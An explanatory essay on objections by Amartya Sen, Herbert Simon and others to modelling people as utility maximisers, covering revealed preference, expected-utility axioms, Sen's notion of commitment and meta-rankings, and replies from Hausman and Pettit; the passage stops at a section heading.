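# Objections by Sen, Simon and other economists to modelling people as utility maximisers

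## What does it mean to describe a person as a utility maximiser?

In economics, a utility maximiser is someone who has a single ranking of outcomes and always takes the highest-ranked one they can get. Economists usually write the ranking as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The theory of consumer demand and most of game theory rest on this model. AI researchers use it too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how many machine-learning systems are designed to infer a numerical reward from a person's behaviour, on the assumption that the person is roughly maximising it.

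The model's two best-known critics are Amartya Sen and Herbert Simon. Sen, an economist and philosopher, argues that it leaves out much of what motivates people and is a poor guide to how well their lives go. Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and early AI, argued that people cannot do the maximising that economists ascribe to them. Their objections are easy to misunderstand, partly because the word "utility" has changed meaning and partly because the formal model commits economists to less than its name suggests.

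### From pleasure to ranking

For most nineteenth-century economists, utility was a quantity of pleasure. Francis Edgeworth built a mathematical theory on this idea in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He treated man as a "pleasure machine" and compared the pursuit of pleasure with the way physical systems maximise energy. His first principle of economics was that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest". Baccini (2025) reads the book as an attempt to turn utilitarianism into an exact science. On this reading, Edgeworth gave each individual a capacity for pleasure that depended on their place in the evolutionary order, and concluded that those with more capacity should get more means.

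Edgeworth did not think his first principle literally true. Just before stating it, he allowed for people somewhere between the pure egoist and the pure utilitarian, for whom the happiness of others "counts for a fraction" of their own. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, asks why Edgeworth devoted so much talent to a principle he believed to be false. One reason is that Edgeworth thought it close enough to the truth in war and trade, the activities to which he applied it. Another is that he was answering the old and rather abstract question of whether a society of egoists could arrive at a good result. In his model, a competitive market settles on outcomes that no group of traders could improve on by dealing only among themselves, and as the number of traders grows, almost no other outcomes have that property. One can check that result without asking whether real people are egoists. Sen objects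 that economic theory adopted the assumption of egoism from this question and then kept it.

Economists, however, stopped treating utility as a measure of pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the change to Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909. Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, so social scientists should restrict themselves to comparing whether a person puts X above Y. John Hicks and Roy Allen took this argument further in 1934. Economists used to hold that a person prefers X because X yields more utility, but now they give X the higher utility number because the person prefers it.

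### The ranking and its numbers

A ranking must be complete and transitive to count as a preference ordering. It is complete if, given any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if a person who finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, also finds x at least as good as z.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, uses a simple illustration to show how a ranking can be turned into numbers. Imagine someone writing outcomes on lined paper, with better ones higher up and ties on the same line. If the ranking is complete, every outcome has a line, and if it is also transitive, no outcome needs more than one. The person then numbers the lines, giving higher lines bigger numbers. Any numbering that does this is a utility function, so for three lines, 3, 2, 1 works as well as 900, 5, 4. With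 a finite list of outcomes, such a function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. Because the numbers only record the ranking, it would be a mistake to say that the person picks a banana over an apple because the banana has more utility.

The usual defence of transitivity as a requirement of rationality is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. She owns A, pays ten cents to swap it for C, pays ten more to swap C for B, and ten more to swap B for A. She has her original stamp back and is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that she would still pay some sum at every round. Completeness is harder to defend as a requirement of rationality. Hausman sees nothing irrational in being unable to rank two options, and Sen departs from the model in part by allowing incomplete preferences, which leave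 some pairs unranked.

### Sure things and gambles

Suppose Nora ranks three jobs: the museum first, the bank second, the call centre last. The bank has made her a firm offer that expires today. The museum will decide next week, and she thinks she has a 60% chance there. If she turns the bank down and the museum rejects her, she will end up at the call centre.

Nora's ranking of the jobs is not enough to determine whether she should take the gamble. If we number the jobs 3, 2 and 1 and weight each number by its probability, the gamble averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, which beats the bank's 2. But 10, 9 and 1 represent the same ranking equally well, and with those numbers the gamble averages 6.4 against the bank's 9, so the advice changes to choosing the bank.

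Nora's ranking doesn't show how far apart the jobs are for her. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure this using gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with a similar three-way choice. We assign the call centre 0 and the museum 1, then ask Nora what chance of getting the museum job, with the call centre as the alternative, would make her indifferent between gambling and taking the bank job. If she answers 75%, the bank gets 0.75.

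The probability-weighted average is now meaningful, and economists call it expected utility. At a 60% chance, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which is less than 0.75, so she should take the bank job. At 80%, it is worth 0.8, so she should hold out for the museum job. The scale's starting point and unit size are still arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives the jobs values of 5, 4 and 1 but doesn't change what she should choose. The gamble is then worth 3.4 at a 60% chance and 4.2 at 80%, compared with 4 for the bank job.

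The scale also applies only to Nora. A friend who gave the same ranking and the same 75% would have the same numbers, even if the friend were thrilled by the museum and Nora thought it only the best of several poor options.

### What the representation theorem establishes

All this took for granted that Nora judges gambles by their average. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern showed what her preferences must be like for that to hold. Their result is a representation theorem, meaning a proof that preferences with a certain structure can be written as the maximisation of some function. It has four axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, now applied to gambles as well as to sure outcomes. The others are these:

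- **Continuity.** If Nora ranks the museum above the bank and the bank above the call centre, some mixture of museum and call centre is exactly as good to her as the bank. No outcome is so bad that she would refuse even the tiniest risk of it.
- **Independence.** If she likes the bank at least as much as the call centre, she likes "heads the bank, tails some other prize" at least as much as "heads the call centre, tails that same prize", whatever the other prize may be. What two gambles have in common should not affect how she compares them.

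Continuity sounds wrong to many people, who say they would never risk death for ten dollars. The encyclopedia answers that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. Independence has been harder to defend, because thoughtful people violate it in experiments and often stand by their choices afterwards. The theory also makes a technical assumption that a gamble whose prizes are further gambles is worth the same as a single gamble with the same overall odds, which excludes people who value the extra round because they enjoy gambling.

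A person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if the person ranks gambles as if by expected utility. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory* stresses that such a person need not even have the concept of expected utility, because the theory is a way of assessing the results of a decision procedure, not a procedure itself. The theory is therefore compatible with the fact that people don't calculate expected utilities when they shop. A stronger objection would be that people's actual shortcuts lead to choices that break the axioms, which takes evidence to settle.

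The theorem also doesn't imply that people are selfish. In one of Hausman's examples, parents choosing shoes for a seven-year-old are thinking about the child's feet, not their own welfare, and their preferences can still be consistent. Hausman accuses Sen of sometimes blurring the distinction between preference and welfare by writing as if preferring something meant thinking oneself better off with it. But Sen also writes that, under the formal definition, a consistent person will appear to maximise their own utility whether they are a "single-minded egoist or a raving altruist". He objects when economists interpret this utility, which only represents choices, as the chooser's personal welfare.

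### Reading preferences off choices

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson tried to study preference entirely through what people choose, without asking what they feel or judge. If Nora takes a job at the bank when she could have taken one at the call centre, she has revealed that she finds the bank job at least as good. Inferring people's preferences from their choices in this way is called revealed preference.

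The practice requires choices to be consistent. Under Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), someone who chooses x when y is available never chooses y and rejects x from any menu that contains both. Suppose an employment agency offers Nora a job at a bank or a call centre, and she takes the bank. Later it offers her the bank, the call centre or a warehouse. She would violate WARP by taking the call centre, but not by taking the bank again or by taking the warehouse, which she had never turned down.

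If Nora's choices satisfy WARP, we can recover her whole ranking from them, provided that we have her choices from enough menus and that she may name more than one option when they tie. We count x as at least as good as y if she has ever chosen x when y was on offer. She chooses something from every pair, so the ranking is complete. To show that it is transitive, suppose x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z. If z is among her picks from x, y and z together, WARP implies that y is too, and if y is among them, so is x. She picks something, so x must be among her picks. She has therefore chosen x when z was on offer, which makes x at least as good as z.

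The proof is sound, but Hausman thinks the ranking it produces should not be called a "preference", because choices also depend on beliefs. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, when in fact he could still elope with her. If preferences are defined by actual choices, he prefers death to eloping. People also have preferences over things they never get to choose. In *Pride and Prejudice* Darcy cannot choose whether Elizabeth accepts him, but nobody can predict whether he will propose without knowing how much he wants her to accept. One could define preference by what people *would* choose, but hypothetical choices are no easier to observe than states of mind. Some economists still treat maximising utility and choosing as the same thing, and some philosophers defend them on the ground that economists often have good reason to leave the causes of choice unexamined. That may justify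 using choices as evidence of preferences, but it is hard to see how it justifies defining preferences as choices.

Sen argues that the approach presumes "both too little and too much". It presumes too little because there are other ways to learn about people's preferences and welfare than by watching them choose, and too much because a choice may be a compromise in which personal welfare is only one consideration. He also calls the resulting theory "remarkably mute", since it explains behaviour by preferences that are themselves defined by behaviour. He grants that the theory has some content, because people could turn out to be inconsistent. But inconsistency is hard to test for in daily life. If Nora picks the bank in March and the call centre in June, she may have broken WARP, or her tastes may have changed.

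### Three tasks for one ranking

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2001), in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of 'preference'*, observes that the concept of preference does "triple duty" for economists: it grounds their theories of behaviour, of rationality and of welfare. An economist might use Nora's utility function to predict that she will accept the bank's offer, call her irrational if no such function fits her choices, and conclude that she is better off at the museum because she ranks it higher. These are separate claims, and success with one is no evidence for the others, since Nora could be entirely predictable and still wrong about what would be good for her.

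The claims also conflict. People choose partly out of concern for others, for justice or for tradition, so a ranking broad enough to predict their choices will include much that has nothing to do with their own welfare. If those concerns are removed to measure welfare, the ranking no longer predicts the choices. Comparing Nora's welfare with another person's would also require a common unit, which their scales lack.

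Simon mainly criticises the model as a prediction of behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite him among the evidence that people settle for satisfactory options, whereas the model predicts that they optimise. Psychologists and economists who test the axioms in laboratories have mostly challenged the model's predictions too. Simon's argument also bears on the definition of rationality, since a shortcut may be reasonable for someone with limited time and information.

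Sen objects to all three uses. He argues that people sometimes act from commitment, meaning for a reason other than their own expected well-being, which counts against both predicting behaviour from self-interest and inferring welfare from choices. He uses cases of sensible people who violate WARP to challenge consistency as a definition of rationality, and his work on poverty and deprivation to challenge utility as a measure of how well a life goes. He does not object to maximising itself. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, points out that Sen accepts that a rational person will pursue their objectives as far as circumstances allow, provided economists do not assume in advance that those objectives must be self-interested.

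## What did Sen mean by commitment?

Sen introduced commitment, or action for a reason other than one's own expected well-being, in *Rational Fools*, which he first gave as a lecture at Oxford in October 1976. To argue that such action matters to economics, he first had to answer an old argument that it never happens, because whatever people choose must be what they wanted and so must serve their interests.

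### Egoism by definition

Suppose Nora spends her Saturdays on an unpaid shift at a food bank. An economist sees that she chose the shift over staying in bed, gives the shift the higher utility number, and concludes that she goes to further her own interests.

The last step is the problem, because if she had stayed in bed, the same reasoning would have shown that staying in bed furthered her interests. Sen calls this approach definitional egoism, and notes that Joseph Butler was already preaching against it in the 1720s. Under these definitions, even a "class conscious militant" counts as an egoist. Whether people are selfish is a question of fact, so Sen regards settling it by definition as "a robust piece of evasion".

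Sen complained that revealed preference presumes both too little and too much, and both complaints apply to Nora. It presumes too little because the economist could have learned about her preferences without observing her choices, by asking whether she enjoys the shift or noticing whether she is relieved when the organisers cancel it. As a student in Calcutta, Sen sat a literature examination in which candidates had to compare Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and say whom they would choose, as though choosing were the only way to have a view of someone. Revealed preference presumes too much because Nora may also have weighed her tiredness against a promise to the organiser and a belief that nobody should go hungry.

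In the theory of consumer demand, each shopper's utility depends on their own basket of goods. An economist could argue that this is a real claim about selfishness. Sen answers that the theory has this restriction because shoppers directly control only their own basket, or their family's, so it leaves open what they care about.

### Sympathy and commitment

Sen divides concern for others into sympathy and commitment. Sympathy is concern that affects your own well-being, as when "the knowledge of torture of others makes you sick". You show commitment if that knowledge doesn't make you feel personally worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

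An example shows why the difference matters to an economist. Suppose giving her brother a present takes 3 units from Nora's welfare and adds 8 to his. If she is so fond of him that her welfare rises by half of any gain in his, she gets 4 units back and ends up 1 unit better off. Edgeworth had allowed for people like this. Now suppose she gives the present to a stranger whose welfare has no effect on hers, knowing that she will end up 3 units worse off.

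Economists can handle the first case by adding the brother's welfare to Nora's utility function. Some standard results about markets then fail, because they assume that nobody's welfare depends on anyone else's, but the models keep their basic structure. The present to the stranger is harder to accommodate, because Nora has chosen an option that she expects to be worse for her than another she could have had. Commitment therefore breaks the link between what a person chooses and how well off the choice leaves them, and much of economic theory relies on that link.

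Sen says that acting from sympathy is "in an important sense egoistic", since a sympathetic person is pleased by other people's pleasure and pained by their pain. Mark Peacock (2019) qualifies this claim in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*. Sympathy can be merely a feeling that involves no action, as when Nora is happier after hearing that her brother has recovered from an illness. When she does act on it, she may buy him a present entirely for his sake, and her own pleasure in giving it may be a side effect rather than her aim. Peacock concludes that even an act Sen would call egoistic need not aim at maximising one's own welfare.

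Sen first defines commitment narrowly, as choosing an act that one believes will leave one worse off than some available alternative. This excludes people who harm themselves by mistake, because it compares the results they expect, not the results they get. Where the results are uncertain, the comparison is of expected welfare. But the narrow definition misses some cases. Suppose Nora finds a wallet and returns it out of duty, and would have felt such remorse about keeping it that returning it was also best for her. Sen therefore also offers a broader definition, on which an act that is best for the person can still be a commitment if the person would have done it even had it not been best. If Nora would still have returned the wallet when she could have taken a pill to prevent the remorse, she acted from commitment.

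The broader definition is truer to the idea but much harder to apply, as Sen admits, because people often don't know what they would have done in other circumstances. Peacock instead distinguishes committed choices by the person's reason for making them, regardless of how they expect the choice to affect their welfare.

Sen illustrates the contrast between sympathy and commitment with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B takes the large apple. A complains that this was unfair. B asks which apple A would have taken, and A says the smaller one. B replies that A has nothing to complain about, because he got the smaller one. If A would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, B has a point, because B's enjoyment of the large one would have made up for A's loss no matter who chose. A's anger suggests that he would have taken the small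 apple because he thought it was the decent thing to do, and that he expected the same of B.

The story is not conclusive. A never chose, and he may have let B go first hoping that B's manners would leave him the large apple. In that case A was relying on B's commitment without having any himself. Peacock, in *Norms commitment*, discusses Geoffrey Brennan's doubts about whether the story shows commitment at all, and describes a reading on which A is following a norm. Sen gives a clearer example from Bernard Shaw's play *The Devil's Disciple*, in which Richard Dudgeon lets soldiers take him to be hanged in another man's place. The man's wife supposes that Richard did it for her husband's sake or out of love for her. Richard denies both, saying that he had no motive and no interest, but could not take his own neck out of the noose and put another man's into it.

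### Work, public goods and honest answers

Few economic decisions resemble Richard Dudgeon's. Sen readily accepts that commitment plays little part in most shopping. It appears there mainly in boycotts, such as refusing to buy South African avocados, but he thinks it matters much more in other parts of economic life.

One of these is work. An employer cannot watch everyone all the time, and a system of rewards and penalties that made all effort worth the worker's while would be very expensive, if it were possible at all. Employers therefore depend on people who do the job properly without working out what each hour will earn them. Sen was convinced that Britain's economic troubles in the 1970s had a lot to do with this kind of motivation, and that economists had little to say about those troubles because their theory left such motivation out. He gave no evidence for this diagnosis. The more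 general claim, that nobody could run an organisation entirely on personal incentives, depends less on the British case.

Another example is paying for public goods, such as parks and street lighting, which many people can use at once. Imagine a park that would cost $900 and be worth $100 to each of ten households. The town should build it, because the total benefit is $1,000. But if the town asks the households what the park is worth to them and bills them accordingly, each has a reason to understate it. If they all say $50, the total is only $500 and the town drops the plan.

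Economists had devised payment schemes under which telling the truth was each household's best strategy. Sen points out that the schemes work only if people's strategies are limited in certain ways, and that they redistribute money without regard to who needs it. He also doubts that people generally answer questions by working out which answer benefits them most, and he imagines a conversation between two people who do. A stranger asks the way to the railway station. The local points to the post office instead and asks the stranger to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open the envelope to look for valuables. Sen claims only that people don't give the most advantageous answer often enough for economists to assume it as a rule, not that people are always honest. He cites the Norwegian economist Leif Johansen, who argued that no society could survive without norms of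 honesty, and that it needs them precisely where nobody can create an incentive to be honest.

Voting raises a similar difficulty. If a voter would gain $1,000 from her candidate's victory, and has one chance in a million of deciding the election, her vote is worth a tenth of a cent to her. The trip to the polling station costs more than that, yet turnout in large elections is often high. Sen suggests that many people simply want to record their true preference. If they do so from a sense of commitment, their behaviour conflicts with the standard model.

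One could explain much of this without commitment. People may work hard or tell the truth to protect their reputation, because they will profit later if others trust them. The philosopher Ann Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, replies that this explanation conflicts with people's sense that they sometimes act for reasons other than their own desires. She adds that economists who already accept talk of mental states have no theoretical ground for reducing every motive to welfare. Her argument is a good reason not to assume self-interest in advance, but it doesn't show how common commitment is. Sen says that the importance of commitment varies between areas and that watching choices cannot measure it. Researchers have since used experiments on promise-keeping to try to separate it from other motives.

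Commitment isn't always admirable. Sen mentions large firms that keep their prices up without explicit agreement, relying on mutual trust and a sense of obligation that extends only to others in the industry. Much commitment is to a family, a class or a neighbourhood, and falls between concern for oneself and concern for everyone. Edgeworth considered only those two extremes, so when he had shown that people in war and trade are not utilitarians, he thought he had established that they are egoists. They could still have been acting from one of these narrower loyalties.

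### The rational fool and his one ranking

Sen argues that utility theory has too little structure, whereas other critics often say it has too much because human beings are simpler than the theory implies. His complaint is that it gives a person one preference ordering to serve every purpose, which Anderson would later object to as well. Sen says that such a person may be rational in the sense of never choosing inconsistently, but if he has no use for the distinctions between his welfare, his idea of what should be done and his actual choices, "he must be a bit of a fool". Sen also calls the purely economic man "close to being a social moron".

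The rational fool is foolish because he has only one ranking, however well he calculates. He need not be selfish, since a fool whose only ranking put the good of humanity first would have the same defect. He could not say "I know I should, but I don't want to", or "I did it, though it was bad for me", because each statement requires comparing two rankings.

The economist John Harsanyi had already proposed giving each person two preference rankings, one for their subjective preferences and one for their ethical preferences. Ethical preferences are those the person would have if they took an impartial view and supposed that they were equally likely to end up in anybody's position. Sen welcomes the distinction but thinks two rankings are still too few, because someone who makes sacrifices for their neighbourhood is neither being impartial nor pursuing their own welfare.

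His own proposal is a meta-ranking, which is a ranking of rankings. Suppose that one Saturday Nora's mother is ill, a friend has a spare concert ticket, and the food bank is short of volunteers. Nora thinks the need is greatest at the food bank, but she has no particular feeling for the people who use it. She can rank the three ways of spending the day from several points of view:

| Point of view | First | Second | Third |
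|---|---|---|---|
| M: her moral principles | food bank | mother | concert |
| C: what she would actually choose | mother | food bank | concert |
| A: her welfare, including sympathy | mother | concert | food bank |
| B: her welfare, leaving out sympathy | concert | mother | food bank |

Nora could learn from a morality with only one ranking that M is best and that everything else falls short. Sen's example of a meta-ranking puts these four rankings in the order M, C, A, B, so she also learns that acting on C is a smaller failing than acting on A, and that even A is better than B. This helps someone who usually compromises between morality and other aims. The meta-ranking need not be complete, and Sen expects that it often won't be.

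People can rank their preferences on grounds other than morality. A smoker may wish that they liked smoking less. A heroin user may judge that, given their present tastes, they are better off with the drug, and still prefer not to have those tastes. Sen also describes how to use rankings of rankings to measure the strength of someone's preferences. We could ask Nora whether her welfare ranking A is closer to the ranking that swaps her mother and the concert or to the one that swaps the concert and the food bank. If she says the first, the difference in welfare between her mother and the concert must be smaller than the difference between the concert and the food bank. With enough such questions and consistent answers, we could measure her welfare as finely as we liked. This method gives meaningful numbers without the gambles that Ramsey and von Neumann needed. Sen does not claim that it is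 the best method. It depends on information that choices cannot supply, since they reveal at most ranking C.

### Acting on preferences one doesn't have

Meta-rankings also help with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people who each do what is best for themselves get a result that both dislike. Suppose Nora takes the job at the bank and shares a team bonus equally with a colleague, Omar. Each can work hard or coast. In the table, Nora's number comes first and Omar's second. The numbers only rank the four outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

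| | Omar works hard | Omar coasts |
|---|---|---|
| **Nora works hard** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Nora coasts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Omar works hard, Nora gets 4 by coasting and 3 by working. If Omar coasts, she gets 2 by coasting and 1 by working. Coasting is better for her either way, and Omar is in the same position. So they both coast and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had worked. Sen notes that the conflict can persist even if they play many times.

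Now suppose they act as if they had different preferences. Here are Nora's actual ranking and two others that she might act on:

| Outcome | Actual ranking | Works if Omar does | Works regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work hard | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Nora coasts, Omar works | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Nora works, Omar coasts | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both coast | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With the numbers in the last column, working is better for Nora whatever Omar does (4 against 3 if he works, 2 against 1 if he coasts). If both act on that ranking, both work hard, and each gets 3 instead of 2 by their *actual* rankings. The less demanding middle column makes working better only if Omar works too, so two people who act on it also need some assurance that the other will work. With that assurance, they also get 3 each.

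A single ordering cannot represent both Nora's choice and her actual preferences. When she works hard, knowing that Omar will too, she chooses "both work hard" over "Nora coasts, Omar works". A revealed-preference theorist must conclude that she ranks the first at least as high as the second, but she actually prefers the second. If the theorist keeps only the ranking that fits her choice, Nora seems to have got her favourite outcome and never to have faced a dilemma. To say that she did better by acting on preferences she doesn't have, we need one ranking to describe what she did and another to judge how it turned out. A meta-ranking then lets her say which of the three rankings she thinks it best to act on.

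This doesn't make cooperation the better choice for each person separately. Whichever ranking Omar acts on, Nora still does better by her actual preferences if she coasts. If she alone adopts the last column, she gets 1 and he gets 4. A purely self-interested person choosing which ranking to act on would therefore face the same dilemma. Sen's reasoning is closer to Kant's. Nora asks what sort of preferences she would like Omar to have, and then considers having those preferences herself, or acting as though she did. Sen suggests that people who cooperated in laboratory versions of the game may have been more sophisticated than the theory, whereas some game theorists had explained their cooperation by saying that ordinary players weren't clever enough to see that coasting was the only rational choice.

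He also denies that commitment is irrational. The view that rational people always pursue their own interests combines three ideas: that one should judge acts only by their consequences, judge each act separately rather than as part of a rule, and count only the consequences for oneself. Nora could reject any of them. She might feel obliged to do her share whatever the consequences, accept a loss today because she values the rule, or weigh the consequences of each act but include those for Omar. Sen quotes the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who observed that if utilitarians must explain why people should give up their own happiness for someone else's, egoists must explain why people should give up a present pleasure for a future one.

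### Three ways to be self-interested

*Rational Fools* treats self-interest largely as one assumption. In later work, beginning with the essay *Goals, Commitment, and Identity* (1985), Sen divided it into three:

- Self-centred welfare: a person's welfare depends only on their own consumption and the other features of their own life, and not on how anyone else is doing.
- Self-welfare goal: a person's only goal is to maximise their own welfare or, where the results are uncertain, its expected value.
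- Self-goal choice: a person chooses entirely in pursuit of their own goals, whatever those goals are.

A person can satisfy some of these and not others. Sympathy violates self-centred welfare, since Nora's welfare rises with her brother's, but she may still aim only at her own welfare. Commitment, as Sen described it in 1977, violates self-welfare goal. When Nora makes herself worse off by giving to a stranger, she has some goal besides her own welfare. But she may still be pursuing a goal of her own, and Cudd points out that economists can then still describe her as maximising something.

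Sen came to think that commitment can violate self-goal choice too. Suppose Nora cares only about her bonus and her comfort. If she works hard because she accepts a rule of doing her share, her only goal is still her own welfare, but she isn't choosing solely by that goal. Peacock, in *Conclusion*, notes that Sen's account of such cases closely resembles Sen's earlier account of acting on an as-if ranking. More generous goals would not necessarily remove the problem. If Nora wanted money for the food bank and Omar wanted money for a hospital, they could face a game with the same numbers, and each would still serve their own goals better by leaving the work to the other. In *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality* (2005), Sen maintains that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals are unselfish. He says that living in a society gives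 them reasons to take other people's goals into account.

This is the most radical of his claims, and even sympathetic readers tend to reject it. The philosopher Philip Pettit doubts that people can act on goals that are not in some sense their own, while Hausman would count commitment among a person's preferences. Schmid (2009) defends Sen in *Beyond self-goal choice* by considering what people do together. Two musicians playing a duet, for example, share the goal of performing it. Neither can perform it alone, and Schmid thinks it is a mistake to describe their shared goal as two separate goals, one belonging to each player.

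## Can commitment be counted as one more preference?

Suppose the party Nora supports has lost her constituency by about 20,000 votes at each of the last five elections. She is sure her vote will not change the result. It is raining, the polling station is half an hour away by bus, and she would much rather stay at home. She goes anyway, because she thinks citizens ought to vote.

Sen would call this commitment. An economist could answer that Nora evidently wants to do her duty, and that her utility function can include this want along with her others.

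### Putting duty into the utility function

Let *p* be the probability that Nora's vote decides the election, *B* what a win for her party is worth to her, and *c* the cost of the trip. Without duty, voting is worth *pB* − *c*, and since *p* is practically zero, she should stay at home. The economist adds a term *d* for the value she places on doing her duty, which makes voting worth *pB* − *c* + *d*. If the trip costs her the equivalent of $10 and she goes, *d* must be at least $10. If she would have stayed at home had a snowstorm raised the cost to $50, *d* is at most $50.

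This is a good reply, because people who act from duty usually do weigh it against the cost, as Nora would in a snowstorm, and the axioms of utility theory don't limit what a person may care about. But the new term is open to Sen's complaint about revealed preference, that it explains behaviour by something inferred from that same behaviour. To avoid this circularity, the economist has to use *d* to predict something else, such as whether Nora will turn out next time or try to avoid jury service.

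The answer also depends on what the economist means by saying that Nora "wants" to do her duty. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen discusses the economist Gary Becker, who widened rational choice theory to include sympathy. Becker's utility function represents both what a person maximises and that person's own interest. If *d* belongs in such a function, it has to be a benefit to Nora, such as a warm feeling on the way home. That is a claim about her psychology, and it may be false. Sen thinks it is false of people who reason, "no matter what happens to me, I must help her".

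The economist could instead mean only that Nora ranks voting above staying at home once she has taken everything into account. Then *d* can be large even if she gets nothing out of voting. Sen's philosophical critics defend versions of this second claim, which is much harder to refute.

Sen debated the notion of commitment at a workshop in St. Gallen in May 2004. It had already attracted criticism, including from Khalil (1999) in *Sentimental fools*, whose title is a retort to Sen's phrase "rational fools". Introducing the workshop papers, Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, divide Sen's critique into three steps: commitment is important in human behaviour, rational choice theory as most economists interpret it cannot accommodate commitment, and we therefore need a different theory of rational action. Hausman and Pettit accept the first step but reject the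 second, while Schmid accepts all three.

### Preference as an all-things-considered ranking

Hausman thinks economists should use "preference" in only one sense. Peter and Schmid report that he wants the word to mean a person's all-things-considered ranking, which the person reaches after weighing whatever they think relevant. Nora weighs the rain, the lost hour and her duty, and ranks voting first. Her commitment helped shape this ranking, so it cannot also be something that opposes the ranking. On Hausman's usage, she votes in line with her preferences, even though she votes against her inclinations and perhaps against her interests.

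This view concedes a good deal to Sen, because if preferences already include duty, people can get what they prefer and be worse off for it. Suppose the council asks residents what they would pay to keep the polling station open, and Nora says $10, purely because she thinks a town ought to have one. If the council added her $10 to the residents' benefits, it would be counting a sacrifice as a gain. Hausman agrees with Sen that economists should not infer welfare from preferences, but denies that they need a second ranking or a special category of choice to describe what Nora does.

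Whether one ranking is enough depends partly on the prisoner's dilemma. If Nora's only ranking is the one that fits her choice to work hard, the dilemma seems to disappear. Hausman can still describe what she and Omar gained in terms of their welfare instead of their preferences.

That works when Nora and Omar want the bonus for themselves. It works less well when Nora wants the money for a food bank and Omar wants it for a hospital, because neither is giving up any welfare. Hausman would need some other name for what Nora is trying to achieve (Sen would call it her goal), leaving aside the rules she accepts about how to achieve it.

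Hausman's proposal also gives economists more to explain. They usually take preferences as given and study how people respond to prices and incomes. The standard model can easily account for how a cheaper bus fare would affect Nora's decision to make the trip. But if she came to believe that the government had rigged the election, her ranking itself might change, and an economist could not have predicted this without knowing why she thought she ought to vote.

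### Can a person act on no goal of their own?

Pettit's main objection is to Sen's later claim that people can act without pursuing their own goals. His symposium paper, *Construing Sen on commitment* (2005), treats this claim as a rejection of the belief-desire model of agency, in which people act to get what they want in ways they believe will work. The model is close to common sense. If we ask Nora why she is standing at a bus stop in the rain, we expect her to mention an aim of her own, even if it is only to do what a citizen should. Cudd takes this worry seriously and says that a being whose acts served no goal of its own would seem "robotic, slavish, or simply non-agential".

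Pettit therefore distinguishes two kinds of commitment. In goal-modifying commitment, Nora thinks about her fellow citizens and so makes taking part in the election one of her own goals. In goal-displacing commitment, the goals of other people, or of a group, determine her choice in place of her own. Economists can accommodate goal-modifying commitment by changing the utility function. Only goal-displacing commitment conflicts with the assumption that people choose in pursuit of their own goals, and Pettit thinks this kind of commitment makes no sense as a description of an agent.

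Pettit considers three explanations of why Sen would want to go that far. The one he favours attributes an unusual belief to Sen. According to this belief, people who fit the belief-desire model can deliberate only from standing goals that form an integrated system. Suppose Nora's standing goals are her comfort, her income, her brother's happiness and a win for her party. None of these gives her a reason to catch the bus tonight, so on this view she must be setting her goals aside if she goes. Pettit's alternative is that she has formed a new goal, which may last only for the evening.

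He also distinguishes between phenomenal and non-phenomenal desires, roughly those that one feels as a pull and those that need not feel like anything. Nora feels no desire to go out, but she has a non-phenomenal one, because she is set on going.

This lets Pettit say that Nora acts on her own goals, but it makes her behaviour harder to predict. An economist with a full list of her standing goals would have expected her to stay in. If she can form a new goal on her way to the door, the economist doesn't find out about it until she acts on it.

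One version of this objection is that people "cannot pursue other people's goals without making them their own". Sen replies that someone can refrain from pursuing their own goals single-mindedly without adopting anyone else's. For example, a passenger in a window seat is enjoying the sun when the man beside her asks her to pull down the shade so that he can see his computer game. She thinks the game is a waste of time and that he would be much better off reading her newspaper, but she pulls the shade down. In Sen's view she is following a norm of good behaviour that she approves of, and the norm limits how far she pursues her own goals. She isn't trying to advance the man's well-being, since she doesn't think the game does him any good, and she hasn't adopted his goal of playing it.

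Pettit could say that the passenger's goal is to behave considerately. But people normally look for chances to advance their goals. If considerate behaviour were her goal, she should be pleased when a second passenger asks for a favour, whereas someone who merely accepts the norm may be relieved if nobody asks for anything. Similarly, Nora would be delighted if the council called off the election, which would be odd if her goal were to vote.

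The economist can represent even this attitude by assigning a utility of 0 to "no election", −10 to "Nora votes", and −30 to "Nora stays at home while there is an election". With these utilities, she votes if there is an election but hopes there won't be one. The −30 could represent either guilt or a failure of duty that would matter to her even if she felt no guilt.

Peacock reads Sen as refusing to attribute any goal, whether their own welfare or something else, to people who make such choices. For Peacock, the reason for a committed choice takes the place of a preference. Nora's reason is that citizens ought to vote, which is not a claim about what she wants. Hausman could accept this as an account of how she came to rank voting first. The two philosophers could agree about what goes through her mind and disagree only about whether to call the outcome a preference.

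### What "we" have reason to do

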